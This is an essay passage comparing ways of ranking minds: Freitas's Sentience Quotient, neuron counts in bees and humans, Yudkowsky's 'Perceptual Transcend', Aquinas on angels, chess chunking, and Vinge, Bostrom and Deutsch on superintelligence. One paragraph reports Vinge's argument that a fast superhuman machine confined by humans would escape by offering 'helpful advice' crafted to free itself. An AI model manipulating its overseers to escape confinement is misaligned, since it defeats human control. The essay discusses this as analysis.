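Physicists have since criticized this derivation but reached a similar number. According to Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the uncertainty principle restricts how quickly a system can change into a distinguishably different state, not how quickly anyone can measure an energy. On that basis he calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, an SQ of nearly +51. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, argues that energy alone sets no such limit, and that a limit also requires assuming bounds on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) proposes a maximum of about 10⁴³ bits per second for a processor of any mass that takes one step at a time, so a one-kilogram processor of that type could score no more than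 +43. On any of these figures, humans would be at least 30 points below the maximum.

### Conversation between distant minds

Freitas suggests that there is a "communication gap", a difference in SQ beyond which no two beings can converse meaningfully, and he thinks that messages across ten points or more can't mean much. He writes that people find it extremely hard to communicate with apes and whales, even though the gap is a few points at most. The furthest they can reach is to plants, with which they "communicate" by watering and fertilizing them. A being at +50 would be 37 points above humanity, and Freitas compares a conversation with it to discussing Shakespeare with trees or rocks. His earlier book *Xenology* (1979) expresses a ten-point gap as the difference between a being that reads about a book a month and one that reads 8,000 books a second.

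Freitas's own figures count against this inference. He puts all animals with neurons, from insects to mammals, within several points of the human value, and his examples include honeybees and rotifers, which are microscopic water animals. People can't discuss Shakespeare with a rotifer either, and the small gap in SQ can't be the reason. A difference in speed isn't an obvious barrier to communication, since the faster party can wait for the slower one to reply.

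Two minds can also be far apart on the scale without thinking differently. If two people had the same thoughts at the same moments, but one had a brain made of material ten billion times as heavy, they would be ten points apart.

### Why a bee outscores a person

The heavy brain loses ten points because SQ measures efficiency, as miles per gallon does for vehicles. A moped gets more miles per gallon than a coach, but it carries fewer passengers. If all neurons work at about the same rate, a brain's SQ depends only on how many neurons it has per kilogram.

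Newer counts show that SQ ranks animals badly, since it places bees above humans. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives the human brain a mass of about 1.5 kg and 86 billion neurons. At 1,000 bits per second per neuron, its SQ is +13.8. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a honeybee worker about 810,000 neurons in a brain of about one cubic millimetre, which would weigh roughly a milligram. At the same rate per neuron, the bee scores +14.9. In *Sex- and Male-Morph-Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, Barrett and Godfrey (2026) counted about 360 cells per microgram in the brains of female desert bees, which would give +14.6, although their count includes cells other than neurons.

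The bee's advantage follows from a general pattern. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022), Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues compiled neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals and found that larger brains have a lower density of neurons. SQ therefore tends to mark animals down for having large brains. Kverková and colleagues conclude that density alone is not a meaningful guide to a brain's processing capacity.

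Neurons in different species may not work at the same rate. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. This supports similar rates only indirectly, because glucose use measures energy rather than information processing, and the study included no insects. Even if honeybee neurons processed only a tenth as much as human neurons, the bee would still roughly tie with the human.

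Josephson gates are a more extreme case. A single gate can only switch, yet it scores ten points more than a human brain. Freitas partly anticipated the problem, writing that SQ marks only the maximum *potential* intellect and that a brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid if it was very small or badly programmed. But a gate by itself has no such potential. Its score reflects what a kilogram of gates might do if somebody could connect, cool and program them.

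### Which mass, and which bits?

Freitas leaves out the mass of the wiring and cooling when he scores the gate. Robert Bradbury defended SQ on an internet mailing list, but he conceded in *Sentience Quotient* (1999) that although a gas of photons might score very highly, it would be cheating to ignore the material needed to produce it.

Freitas counted mass differently at different times. *Xenology* divides the processing rate by all the mass a being needs, which for a human is the whole body. It also uses a lower processing rate, which it calculates by assuming 10¹⁰ neurons, each with 1,000 connections and a rate of 1,000 bits per second, and then dividing by 10,000 because so much of the brain's work is redundant. The result is 10¹² bits per second, which gives a 70 kg person a score of about +10. This is three points below +13. Using the body's mass instead of the brain's accounts for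 nearly two of those points, and the lower rate accounts for the other.

Bees still rank above people when whole bodies are counted. Applying the same method to the newer cell counts gives a score of +11.1 for a 70 kg person and +11.8 for one of Barrett and Godfrey's female bees, weighing 0.22 g.

The processing rate is no easier to determine. Freitas gives the Venus flytrap one bit per second because it counts two touches before it closes on an insect. Bradbury thought a plant might score between +4 and +6, since it moves fluids around and turns genes on and off. They counted different events as information processing, and the definition of SQ doesn't specify which events count. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bradbury in *Re: Sentience Quotient* (1999), doubted that anyone could objectively assign a number of bits per second to something like a rock.

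*Xenology* estimates that human consciousness processes only 0.1 to 1 bit per second per kilogram. If only conscious processing counted, a person would score between −1 and 0, lower than a flytrap.

These uncertainties also affect the levels of mind that Freitas added to his scale. *Xenology* speculates that a new kind of awareness appears about every ten points, with simple reactivity at 0, consciousness at +10 and four higher kinds up to +50. Like the S-levels of Orion's Arm, these levels are meant to differ in kind, but Freitas admits that their number is arbitrary and that he chose six mainly for convenience. If consciousness did begin near +10, bees would meet the threshold at least as easily as people.

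### Total processing rate

An obvious fix is to ignore mass and rank brains by their total processing rate. Freitas comes close to this in *Xenology* when he writes that two civilizations meeting for the first time could each learn how "smart" the other was from its total capacity to process information. This ranking puts people far above insects. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 199,000 neurons in a fruit fly, so at equal rates per neuron a human brain processes over 400,000 times as much. Counting neurons also avoids some of the errors of judging animals by their size. Kverková and colleagues report that a 90 kg Nile crocodile has about 83 million neurons, while a goldcrest, a 4.5 g bird, has 164 million.

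But a single Josephson gate, at 10¹¹ bits per second, is still 500 times faster than the fruit fly. Elephants are a problem too. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. Of these, 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, which the researchers suggest may be related to specialized control of sensation and movement. Anyone who ranks by total rate must either place elephants above people or give cerebellar neurons less weight. Giving them less weight means judging neurons by what they do, which measuring hardware was meant to avoid.

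A group of small brains can also match the total of a large one without matching its abilities. A golden hamster has 84 million neurons, so about a thousand hamsters have as many as one person, but hamsters can't learn algebra in any number.

Biologists have long used another correction, the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for a body of its size. The idea is that large bodies need large brains to run them, and any surplus is available for thinking. Humans have a high EQ, about seven relative to other mammals, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. But EQ ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the opposite order to their cognitive ability. Kverková and colleagues distrust EQ because a species can raise it by evolving a smaller body, with no change to its brain, and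 because two brains of the same size can have very different numbers of neurons.

### What hardware can order

Processing rate has a ratio scale, but that doesn't mean capability has one. If engineers double a computer's speed and change nothing else, its total processing rate doubles and its SQ rises by 0.3, but whether it is now twice as intelligent depends on the task. If it adds up columns of figures, it can handle a column twice as long in the same time. If it solves puzzles by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, and it could previously manage 40 choices in an hour, it can now manage 41, because each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. If its program can't do a task at all, the extra speed makes no difference.

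A better program can matter more than a faster machine. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer could read from the top, which might take a million steps. It could also check the middle name, discard the half that can't contain the target, and repeat, which takes at most 20 steps. In the worst case, a computer using the second method finishes first even if it is 10,000 times slower. Any scale based on hardware would still rank it below the faster machine for this task.

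Hardware does limit what a machine can do. Its processing rate caps the number of operations it can perform in a second, and of two machines running the same program, the one with more of every resource should do at least as well. But machines can't always be ranked by hardware alone. If one is faster and another has more memory, neither has more of every resource. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of how astronomers might detect alien technology, lists separate physical limits for storing, processing and transmitting information. For brains, Kverková and colleagues consider the number of neurons, the connections and distances between them, and the speed of their signals.

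## Ranking minds by what they find obvious

A processing rate doesn't measure how a mind organizes what it processes. Another proposal addresses this by ranking minds by how much they grasp as a whole rather than work out piece by piece. Medieval theologians applied this idea to angels, and in 1996 a teenager on the internet applied it to the minds that might come after humans.

### Four criteria and two kinds of thought

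The teenager was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message to a mailing list for futurists, Yudkowsky (1996) defined "smartness" by what a mind sees as obvious, what it sees as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He took the definition from his essay "Staring into the Singularity".

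The definition depends on the difference between primitives and structures. A *semantic primitive* is a unit of thought that a mind handles without working through its parts. A *semantic structure* is a combination of primitives, which the mind has to assemble or take in bit by bit. For most adults, a friend's face is a primitive and the plot of a detective novel is a structure. A mind may arrive at either one alone or only after someone has shown it the answer, which makes four possibilities.

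| | Gets there alone | Gets there once shown |
|---|---|---|
| Handles it whole | Obvious | Obvious in retrospect |
| Works through its parts | Can invent | Can comprehend |

An adult finds it obvious that a cup pushed off a table will fall. The dog in a well-known photograph of a Dalmatian on dappled ground is "obvious in retrospect". Most people see only black blotches at first, but when somebody points out the dog, they see it immediately and can't stop seeing it. A mathematician who finds a proof after a month's work has invented a structure, while a student who spends a day following the proof, and could never have found it, has comprehended one.

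Anything obvious to a mind is also obvious to it in retrospect, and a mind can comprehend anything it can invent. But neither "obvious in retrospect" nor "can invent" includes the other, because a mind may see the Dalmatian only when told it is there, and may invent a proof that it can never take in at a glance.

### Reading words and spelling letters

To understand "The ship sank before dawn yesterday", someone who reads whole words has to put together six words, while someone who spells out each word has to put together thirty letters. After a stroke, some people have to read letter by letter because of a condition called pure alexia. They can still identify letters, but they no longer recognize words at a glance, and each extra letter in a word adds to the time they take to read it.

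Someone who reads by spelling out each word can work out the same meaning as a fluent reader, given enough time and a notepad. But she may forget the start of a long sentence before she reaches the end, and she will notice late or never anything that depends on holding many words in mind at once, such as a pun or a contradiction between two distant lines. Yudkowsky's greater minds would have a similar advantage over the fluent reader, but they would take in whole arguments or whole sciences as easily as the fluent reader takes in words.

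Yudkowsky used a similar case a few days before he posted his definition, in reply to someone who doubted that a mind could ever exceed human comprehension. He imagined a man who had lost the part of his brain that handles vision, along with all memory of seeing. Yudkowsky said the man could understand a picture by M. C. Escher, whose staircases and waterfalls form impossible loops, but only intellectually, as a problem about which constraints fit together. The man could prove that the staircase was impossible, but it would never look wrong to him.

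A later essay, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998), also uses the example of letters and words, but gives the advantage to the mind that understands letters. It proposes that extra brain cells devoted to an ability would bring a "finer perceptual granularity", meaning that a mind could break a concept into its constituents almost instantly and think in terms of them. Yudkowsky wrote that six billion people who knew a trillion words between them would have little advantage over an AI that had heard only a hundred words but had worked out the concept of a letter, and could then spell words it had never met.

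Larger units are therefore not always better. A reader who saw only whole words, and not the letters in them, would read familiar text quickly but struggle with a misprint or a new name. The most capable reader sees whole words and can also pick out the letters when they matter. Yudkowsky's 1996 definition allows for this because it also counts what a mind can do with its primitives, but the size of their units alone is not enough to rank two minds.

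### Finding an answer and checking one

Yudkowsky compared the difference between "obvious" and "obvious in retrospect", and between "can invent" and "can comprehend", to the difference between P and NP in the theory of computation. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution within such a limit, whether or not it can find one that quickly.

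One puzzle is to find numbers among 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 that add up to 120. There are 64 possible selections, including the empty one. Once somebody suggests 23, 31 and 66, checking takes two additions. With 60 numbers there are more than 10¹⁸ selections, but checking any one of them still takes at most 59 additions. No known method for this problem avoids such explosive growth in every case.

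The comparison helps explain why a mind might comprehend far more than it can invent, and why extra speed would not close the gap, since speed barely helps a search through every combination. Yudkowsky said only that the two differences were "somewhat like" each other, and he was right to be cautious. Mathematicians have not proved that P and NP are different classes. The classes also describe how effort grows as problems get larger without limit, while a mind's four abilities depend on what it can do with the memory and patience it has.

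### The Perceptual Transcend

In the same message, Yudkowsky used the term *Perceptual Transcend* for a step up from one kind of mind to another. To the new mind, everything the earlier mind could invent is obvious, and everything it could comprehend is obvious in retrospect. The step happens when the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. He imagined a mind perceiving all of human knowledge in a single flash, as people now take in a picture.

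The gain comes from compounding. Suppose a mind can hold five units in one thought, and each unit is a word. If every five-word phrase became a unit, the mind could hold 25 words at once, still as five units. It could also build structures out of phrases, as it once did out of words.

A Perceptual Transcend has a property that most comparisons between minds lack: it guarantees dominance on all four criteria. Write O, R, I and C for the sets of things that the earlier mind finds obvious, finds obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend, and O′, R′, I′ and C′ for the later mind's sets. By definition, I lies within O′ and C lies within R′. For any mind, O lies within I, and R within C. It follows that:

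- O lies within I, which lies within O′.
- R lies within C, which lies within R′.
- I lies within O′, which lies within I′.
- C lies within R′, which lies within C′.

The later mind is therefore at least as good on every criterion. It is strictly better if the earlier mind could invent something that was not already obvious to it.

Yudkowsky thought such a step would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, by automating the recognition of structures. He left open whether the new mind would also have new types of thought. If it didn't, he argued, it could still combine its new primitives in the old ways, and might develop better ways later. In his worst case, the mind's progress would become entirely automatic, with no conscious creativity. He was modest about the concept, which he said had taken him perhaps thirty seconds to invent. He expected one Transcend beyond humanity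 but doubted there would be a second, because minds at that level would probably find a better way to improve.

Damien Sullivan, posting to the list as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), gave the idea a more modest reading in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*. He pictured human knowledge as a branching tree that people had grown over millennia by trial and error, and a newborn "Power" (Vinge's term) as a mind with the branches already in place. On this reading, the greater mind gets a huge head start, but on the same tree as humans.

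### Aquinas on angels

Thomas Aquinas gave a similar account of greater minds in the *Summa Theologiae*, which he wrote between about 1265 and 1274. In his view, angels have no bodies or senses and know things through intelligible forms, roughly concepts, which God gives them at their creation. He argues in the First Part, question 55, article 3, that higher angels know through more universal forms than lower ones. God knows everything through his own essence alone, while created minds need many forms to know the same things, and the lower the mind, the more forms it needs. Aquinas compares this to how people differ, since some can't grasp a truth until somebody explains every detail, while others of stronger intellect gather much from little.

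Aquinas also answers an objection that applies equally to Yudkowsky. The objection is that universal knowledge seems worse than particular knowledge, since someone who knows only that Socrates is an animal knows less about him than someone who knows that he is a man. Aquinas replies that "universal" can describe either what a mind knows or the means by which it knows it. Knowing only a thing's general nature is a defect, but a mind that knows each particular thing distinctly through one general form is better than a mind that needs a separate form for each. A higher angel's concepts are universal in this second sense, so they are not vague. A primitive that contains a whole argument differs in the same way from a slogan that merely stands for the argument.

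In question 58, article 3, Aquinas asks whether angels reason step by step. He says that humans do because their intellectual light is weak. They move from one known thing to another to reach new conclusions. If they saw all the consequences of a principle as soon as they saw the principle, they would not need to reason. Angels see consequences this way in everything they know by nature. They understand syllogisms, and they see effects in causes and causes in effects, but they don't use syllogisms to find things out.

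A mind after a Perceptual Transcend also has fewer, wider units and needs no intermediate steps. Aquinas, however, gets a total order, which he derives from other parts of his philosophy. He holds that because angels have no matter to distinguish them, each must be its own species (question 50, article 4). He also holds, following Aristotle, that differences of form always bring inequality, because forms are like whole numbers, which differ by the addition or removal of a unit (question 47, article 2). If both claims are true, one of any two angels must be higher. Someone who rejects them can still accept that a mind with fewer and wider forms is better, but has no guarantee that one of any two minds will have fewer and wider forms than the other.

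Immanuel Kant describes a related idea, the "intuitive intellect", in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Human understanding starts from general concepts and depends on the senses for particular cases, whereas an intuitive intellect would start with a whole and see its parts in it. Kant claimed only that the idea involves no contradiction. He used it as a contrast to show what is peculiar to human thought, and did not propose a scale of minds.

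### The argument on the mailing list

Eric Watt Forste replied to Yudkowsky's definition the next day. He objected that Yudkowsky was offering "a measure of smartness" without proposing a way to measure anything. He had also come to think that what people call intelligence is a cluster of fundamentally different skills that nobody had yet separated. Each skill might be measurable some day, but he pointed out that even something as simple as a desktop workstation had no general benchmark. When people asked him to optimize software, he always had to ask which aspect of its performance they meant. In his view, improving one area of a complex system nearly always made another worse.

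Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He agreed that there are many kinds of primitive, including visual images, motor skills and causal links, and that one person might be good at rotating mental images but clumsy, while another might trace single causal links well but fail to link them into long chains. He suggested that the SAT, the American university admission test, measures the ability to trace single causal links, and that Rubik's Cube could probably measure skill with visual primitives. These suggestions are weak. His evidence about the SAT, given in a later message, was the contrast between his own very high score at the age of eleven and his less remarkable IQ. A person can also learn to solve Rubik's Cube by memorizing sequences of moves, with little skill at visualizing.

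His better reply was that even if there was no general benchmark for workstations, as might be the case, his PowerCenter 120 still beat his old Plus. The Plus was an Apple computer from 1986, and the PowerCenter was ten years newer and faster at practically everything. This answers the claim that nobody can rank anything without an agreed benchmark. It doesn't help rank two machines from the same year when one has better graphics and the other has more memory, which was the kind of choice Forste faced at work.

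Another critic, whom Yudkowsky quoted without naming, denied that any general skill of problem-solving exists. Yudkowsky replied with a simpler definition, in which one system is smarter than another if it can solve more problems or solve them more elegantly. Under this definition, if one system solves more problems and the other solves them more elegantly, each is smarter than the other. To avoid what he called another lecture on there being several types of smartness, Yudkowsky then restricted his claim to the type that rotates mental pictures, which he said was precise and open to experiment. He was right, since Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown in 1971 that people take steadily longer to decide whether two drawings show the same object as the angle between the drawings increases. But measuring one type of smartness doesn't rank minds overall.

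Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes coming to think instead in terms of optimization processes, which squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Human intelligence and natural selection are both examples. An optimization process is defined by what it brings about, whether or not anything is obvious to it. But a blanket disavowal doesn't identify a mistake in the older proposal, which may still be partly right.

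### When the criteria disagree

Suppose Ruth and Sam each try the same ten puzzles. Ruth sees solutions quickly but loses track of anything long. Sam sees little at first glance, but he can keep working for days.

| | Obvious | Obvious in retrospect | Can invent | Can comprehend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Sam | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

Ruth leads on two criteria and Sam on the other two, so they are incomparable, and which of them has the higher total depends on the weights. People with equal counts can also be incomparable, since two people might each find five puzzles obvious with none in common.

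A defender can answer that the four abilities should rise together because they all depend on primitives. If Ruth and Sam can each hold five units in mind, and Ruth's units are larger, she will see more at a glance and build larger structures. This is a good reason to expect the abilities to rise together among minds that differ only in their units, but minds can also differ in how many units they hold. Someone who can hold four five-letter words has 20 letters in mind, while a speller who can hold 30 separate letters has more, though each of her units is smaller.

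Sullivan suggested that minds far above the human one might be vastly better at inventing things and find vastly more obvious, yet comprehend nothing that humans could not. He repeated the point when Yudkowsky set out his definition, saying that people could understand what such minds invented but couldn't invent it themselves in any practical time. If he is right, these minds would be far ahead of humans on invention but tied with them on comprehension. They would still dominate, because they would be ahead on the other three criteria.

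### What chess masters see

People learn most of what they find obvious, and they learn it for particular subjects. The classic evidence comes from *Perception in Chess* (1973), in which the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players placed only about three correctly.

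The master evidently did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where the beginner saw single pieces. To find where each chunk began and ended, they also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and noted which pieces a player placed after each glance. Pieces placed after the same glance tended to attack or defend one another, stand close together, or share a colour or type. A chunk is very nearly what Yudkowsky meant by a semantic primitive, and the experiment shows that real minds have them and an outsider can detect them.

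Three players is a very small sample, and later work corrected the result for random boards. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed further experiments and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even when the pieces are placed at random. Their explanation was that strong players know so many patterns that a random board will contain a few of them by chance. The master's advantage is therefore slightly broader than first reported, but it still comes from knowledge of chess. In another study that year, Gobet and Simon mirrored positions from left to right. The pieces still attacked and defended one another as before, but players remembered the positions less well, so a pattern that a master sees at once on one side of the board is less obvious on the other.

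An even narrower case comes from a student known as S.F., whom Anders Ericsson and Chase trained for more than a year and a half to remember strings of digits. His span rose from about seven digits to 79, largely because he treated groups of digits as running times, such as a good time for the mile. When the researchers switched to consonants, he could remember about six.

If obviousness depends so much on practice, ranking minds by what they now find obvious will partly rank their education. The master would beat the beginner on chess and might lose to her on bird calls. The best reply is to compare what minds *could* come to find obvious after the same amount of instruction and practice, which comes closer to measuring capability than knowledge. But this requires choosing the subjects and the amount of practice, and the amount could change the ranking because a mind that learns faster at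 first may also stop improving sooner. Equal practice is even harder to define for minds with different senses, since a person and a bat could listen to echoes for the same number of hours and learn from different information.

### Obvious and wrong

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then the ball costs 5 cents. To many people it seems obvious that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

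Taken literally, a measure of what a mind sees as obvious would give its highest score to a mind that found everything obvious, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky could reply that "see" implies success, so nobody can see that the ball costs 10 cents, because it doesn't. Aquinas dealt with the problem by holding that angels can't be mistaken about what they know by nature. Anyone else using the measure has to add the condition that only what a mind grasps correctly counts.

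Applying this condition requires someone to know which answers are correct. This may be easy when the mind is only slightly more capable than the judges, since they can check many answers they couldn't have found. But when they can neither find nor check a claim, they can't tell a mind that sees the truth at once from one that is confidently wrong.

A fair comparison would also record how often each mind finds a falsehood obvious, as well as how many correct answers it gives. Suppose one mind answers nine out of ten puzzles correctly at a glance and is equally sure of its wrong answer to the tenth. Another answers seven correctly at a glance and knows that it needs to work on the other three. The first has the higher count, but the second may be better for building a bridge. Recording both measures gives two minds one more way to be incomparable.

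### Steps instead of seconds

In this proposal, "at once" refers to the number of steps, because a ranking by seconds would only measure speed, which is a separate advantage. If the person who spells out words worked a thousand times faster, she would finish a page before the fluent reader had begun, but she would still be spelling out each word. If every process in the fluent reader's brain were slowed by the same factor, he would still take in each word whole.

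A step is hard to define, because what a reader experiences as one step is many steps in the brain. Recognizing a word takes a person perhaps a quarter of a second. At 200 hertz, the rate Yudkowsky gave for neurons, that is enough time for about 50 signals in sequence, with a vast number of others in parallel.

Counting only the steps that a mind is aware of would rank minds lower for understanding themselves better. Minds with excellent insight into their own workings, like the S1s of Orion's Arm, would have more steps counted than minds with no such insight.

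A better test is to add parts to a task and see whether it takes longer. People with pure alexia take longer to read a word with each extra letter, while a fluent reader's time hardly changes across ordinary short words. Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade found the same contrast in visual search in 1980. People looking for an item of a unique colour took about as long with many items on display as with few. When only the target's combination of colour and shape was unique, each extra item added to the search time. Doubling a mind's speed would halve all these times but would not change which tasks take longer as parts are added.

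This partly answers Forste's complaint that nobody had proposed a measurement. However, a rising line does not prove that a mind takes the parts one at a time, because a process that handles them all in parallel can also slow down as its load increases. The method also measures each task separately, so it can show which things a mind handles whole but does not produce a total.

### Too many combinations to store

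A Perceptual Transcend turns *all* the earlier mind's structures into primitives, and there may be far too many of them to store. Suppose a mind has 10,000 primitives, about as many as the common words an adult knows, and builds structures by placing five in sequence, with repeats allowed. It can build 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, structures. In his 1998 essay, Yudkowsky put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a human brain at 10¹⁴. A brain with that many synapses would have to fit a million structures into each one to store them all ready-made.

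A second Transcend of the same kind would be hopeless, because 10²⁰ primitives can form 10¹⁰⁰ five-part sequences and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of these structures are useless, so a sensible mind would store only the useful ones. Five words drawn at random, for example, rarely make a sentence. Chess players already select in this way. Gobet and Simon's computer simulation supported the usual estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, a tiny selection from the more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. But two minds that can store the same number of primitives could store different ones. If one stored chess and the other music, each would find obvious what the other had to work out.

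Yudkowsky could also say that his greater mind would not need to store structures, since he wrote of *automating* them and compared the result with seeing a picture. People can take in a new picture at a glance because their visual system can process any picture, and a mind might have similar machinery for arguments. This is the strongest form of the proposal, and it avoids the problem of how many structures a mind would have to store. But there is no guarantee that such machinery could handle every structure. Some tasks seem to need a long series of stages, each depending on the one before, and extra hardware working in parallel can't begin one stage until the previous one has finished.

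Representing a structure as a single unit also doesn't make everything about it obvious. Yudkowsky's 1998 essay distinguishes representing something from noticing, understanding and inventing facts about it. A mind could hold each of two theories as a primitive and fail to notice that they contradict each other, just as a fluent reader can know the words "listen" and "silent" for decades without noticing that they have the same letters.

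### Where the ranking holds

These repairs narrow the proposal. To compare two minds, one first fixes a range of subjects and gives both minds the same opportunity to learn. One mind is a full level above the other if it correctly grasps in one step whatever the other can work out in many, correctly sees in one step whatever the other can follow at all once it is shown, and finds falsehoods obvious no more often than the other does. A step is something the mind does in about the same time however many parts are involved.

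This relation is transitive. If one mind is a level above a second, and the second is a level above a third, then whatever the third can work out is obvious to the second. The second can therefore work it out too, which makes it obvious to the first. The same reasoning applies to what each mind can follow, and the condition on falsehoods also holds between the first and third. So the ranking is consistent, and counting the steps in a chain of such minds would give a rough number of levels.

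The order is only partial, though, and doesn't rank most of the pairs people want to compare. Nearly every literate adult can multiply 4,816 by 7,293 on paper, but almost nobody can see the answer at a glance. Even an outstanding mathematician is therefore unlikely to be a full level above an ordinary adult if arithmetic is among the subjects. A pocket calculator gets the product immediately but can't recognize a face, so it isn't above the adult either. Ordinary dominance on the repaired criteria is less demanding and would rank more pairs, but Ruth and Sam would still be incomparable.

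Filling the gaps by relaxing the standard, so that one mind ranks above another if it finds *most* of what the other can work out obvious, can make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose that a child can work out puzzles 1, 2 and 3. Her teacher finds 1 and 2 obvious, and can also work out 4, 5 and 6. A specialist finds 4, 5 and 6 obvious and can do nothing else. The specialist ranks above the teacher, because he finds three of the teacher's five puzzles obvious, and the teacher ranks above the child, because she finds two of the child's three obvious. But the specialist doesn't rank above the child, because he can't do any of the child's puzzles.

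## Whether a greater mind could think what humans cannot

A mind that sees at once what people take a month to work out is still having thoughts that people can have. Many who imagine superhuman minds also expect them to have thoughts that no human could follow, even with unlimited explanation. Whether such thoughts are possible depends on whether minds differ only in degree or also in kind. A racehorse differs from a carthorse in degree, but a bird differs from both in kind, because running faster would never enable a horse to fly.

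### What speed alone gives

Vinge drew this distinction in his 1993 essay, also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, given some years of their own time. The prisoners' only advantage is speed, so they have *weak superhumanity* rather than the *strong* kind.

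A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds and a century in 53 minutes. If a person paused for five seconds before replying, the mind would wait 58 subjective days. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but it would experience three weeks as 57,000 years.

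Speed helps with some tasks far more than others. A mind a million times faster than a person's could do 2,700 years of human reasoning in a day. But it would have to wait 19,000 subjective years to see a bean sprout, which takes a week. In puzzles solved by trying every combination, each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work. A millionfold speed-up is about 20 doublings, so the mind could solve puzzles with only about 20 more choices than a person could in the same time.

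To show that strong superhumanity would be different from a faster mind, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. At a millionfold speed-up this would take less than nine hours, and he evidently expected no such insight unless someone also rewired the dog's mind. Deutsch suggested why speed alone might not help a dog in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*. He said that a dog stuck in a bush shakes itself until it gets free, and has no concept of making matters temporarily worse in order to get out.

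A long time without progress is weak evidence of a limited mind. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that early people had adequate brains but produced almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children never to deviate from tradition. Someone who had watched those people for a thousand years might have wrongly concluded that humans would never do physics.

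The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superhuman minds into three forms in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter for reasons other than speed. Vinge's weak superhumanity is the speed form, and his strong superhumanity is roughly the quality form. Adding more minds helps most with work that can be divided, such as searching a forest, and less with a thought that a single mind has to form.

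Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so all three could bring about the same things in the long run. But a mind could create another that understands something without understanding it itself.

### The case for universality

Deutsch denies that any mind could be superhuman in quality. His argument rests on the theory of computation, and it has three premises:

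1. A general-purpose computer can emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes, if it has enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough time and enough to write on can carry out any computation.
3. All thinking, including the creation and understanding of explanations, is a form of computation.

Deutsch stated the premise about physics in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. The other steps appear in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He concludes that people can think anything any other being can. Minds can differ in speed, memory and the ideas they already have, but people can add to all of these.

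The second premise follows from how little a computer needs to be able to do. Suppose a rule takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and gives 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. Putting the same digit in twice reverses it, since two 1s give 0 and two 0s give 1. Applying the rule to two digits and then reversing the result gives 1 only when both digits are 1, which is the logical operation "and". Engineers can build every operation of a processor by combining copies of this rule. A ten-year-old can apply it with a pencil, so a ten-year-old with endless patience and paper could carry out any program.

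Deutsch used the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answered that if human brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. He cited Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the passage at length.

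### Computable physics and finite paper

The first premise is well supported but not proven, because it depends on what the laws of physics turn out to be. Some people have suggested that the brain is a quantum computer, but that would not affect the argument, because a quantum computer can compute only what an ordinary one can, although it is much faster at some tasks. Others have suggested that the brain uses unknown physics beyond quantum theory, and a mind built on such physics might do things that no program could copy. Deutsch finds this implausible and reports that most researchers in his field agree. But he derives the universality of computation from the known laws of physics, including quantum theory, which he told Patel is false as it stands and will have a successor.

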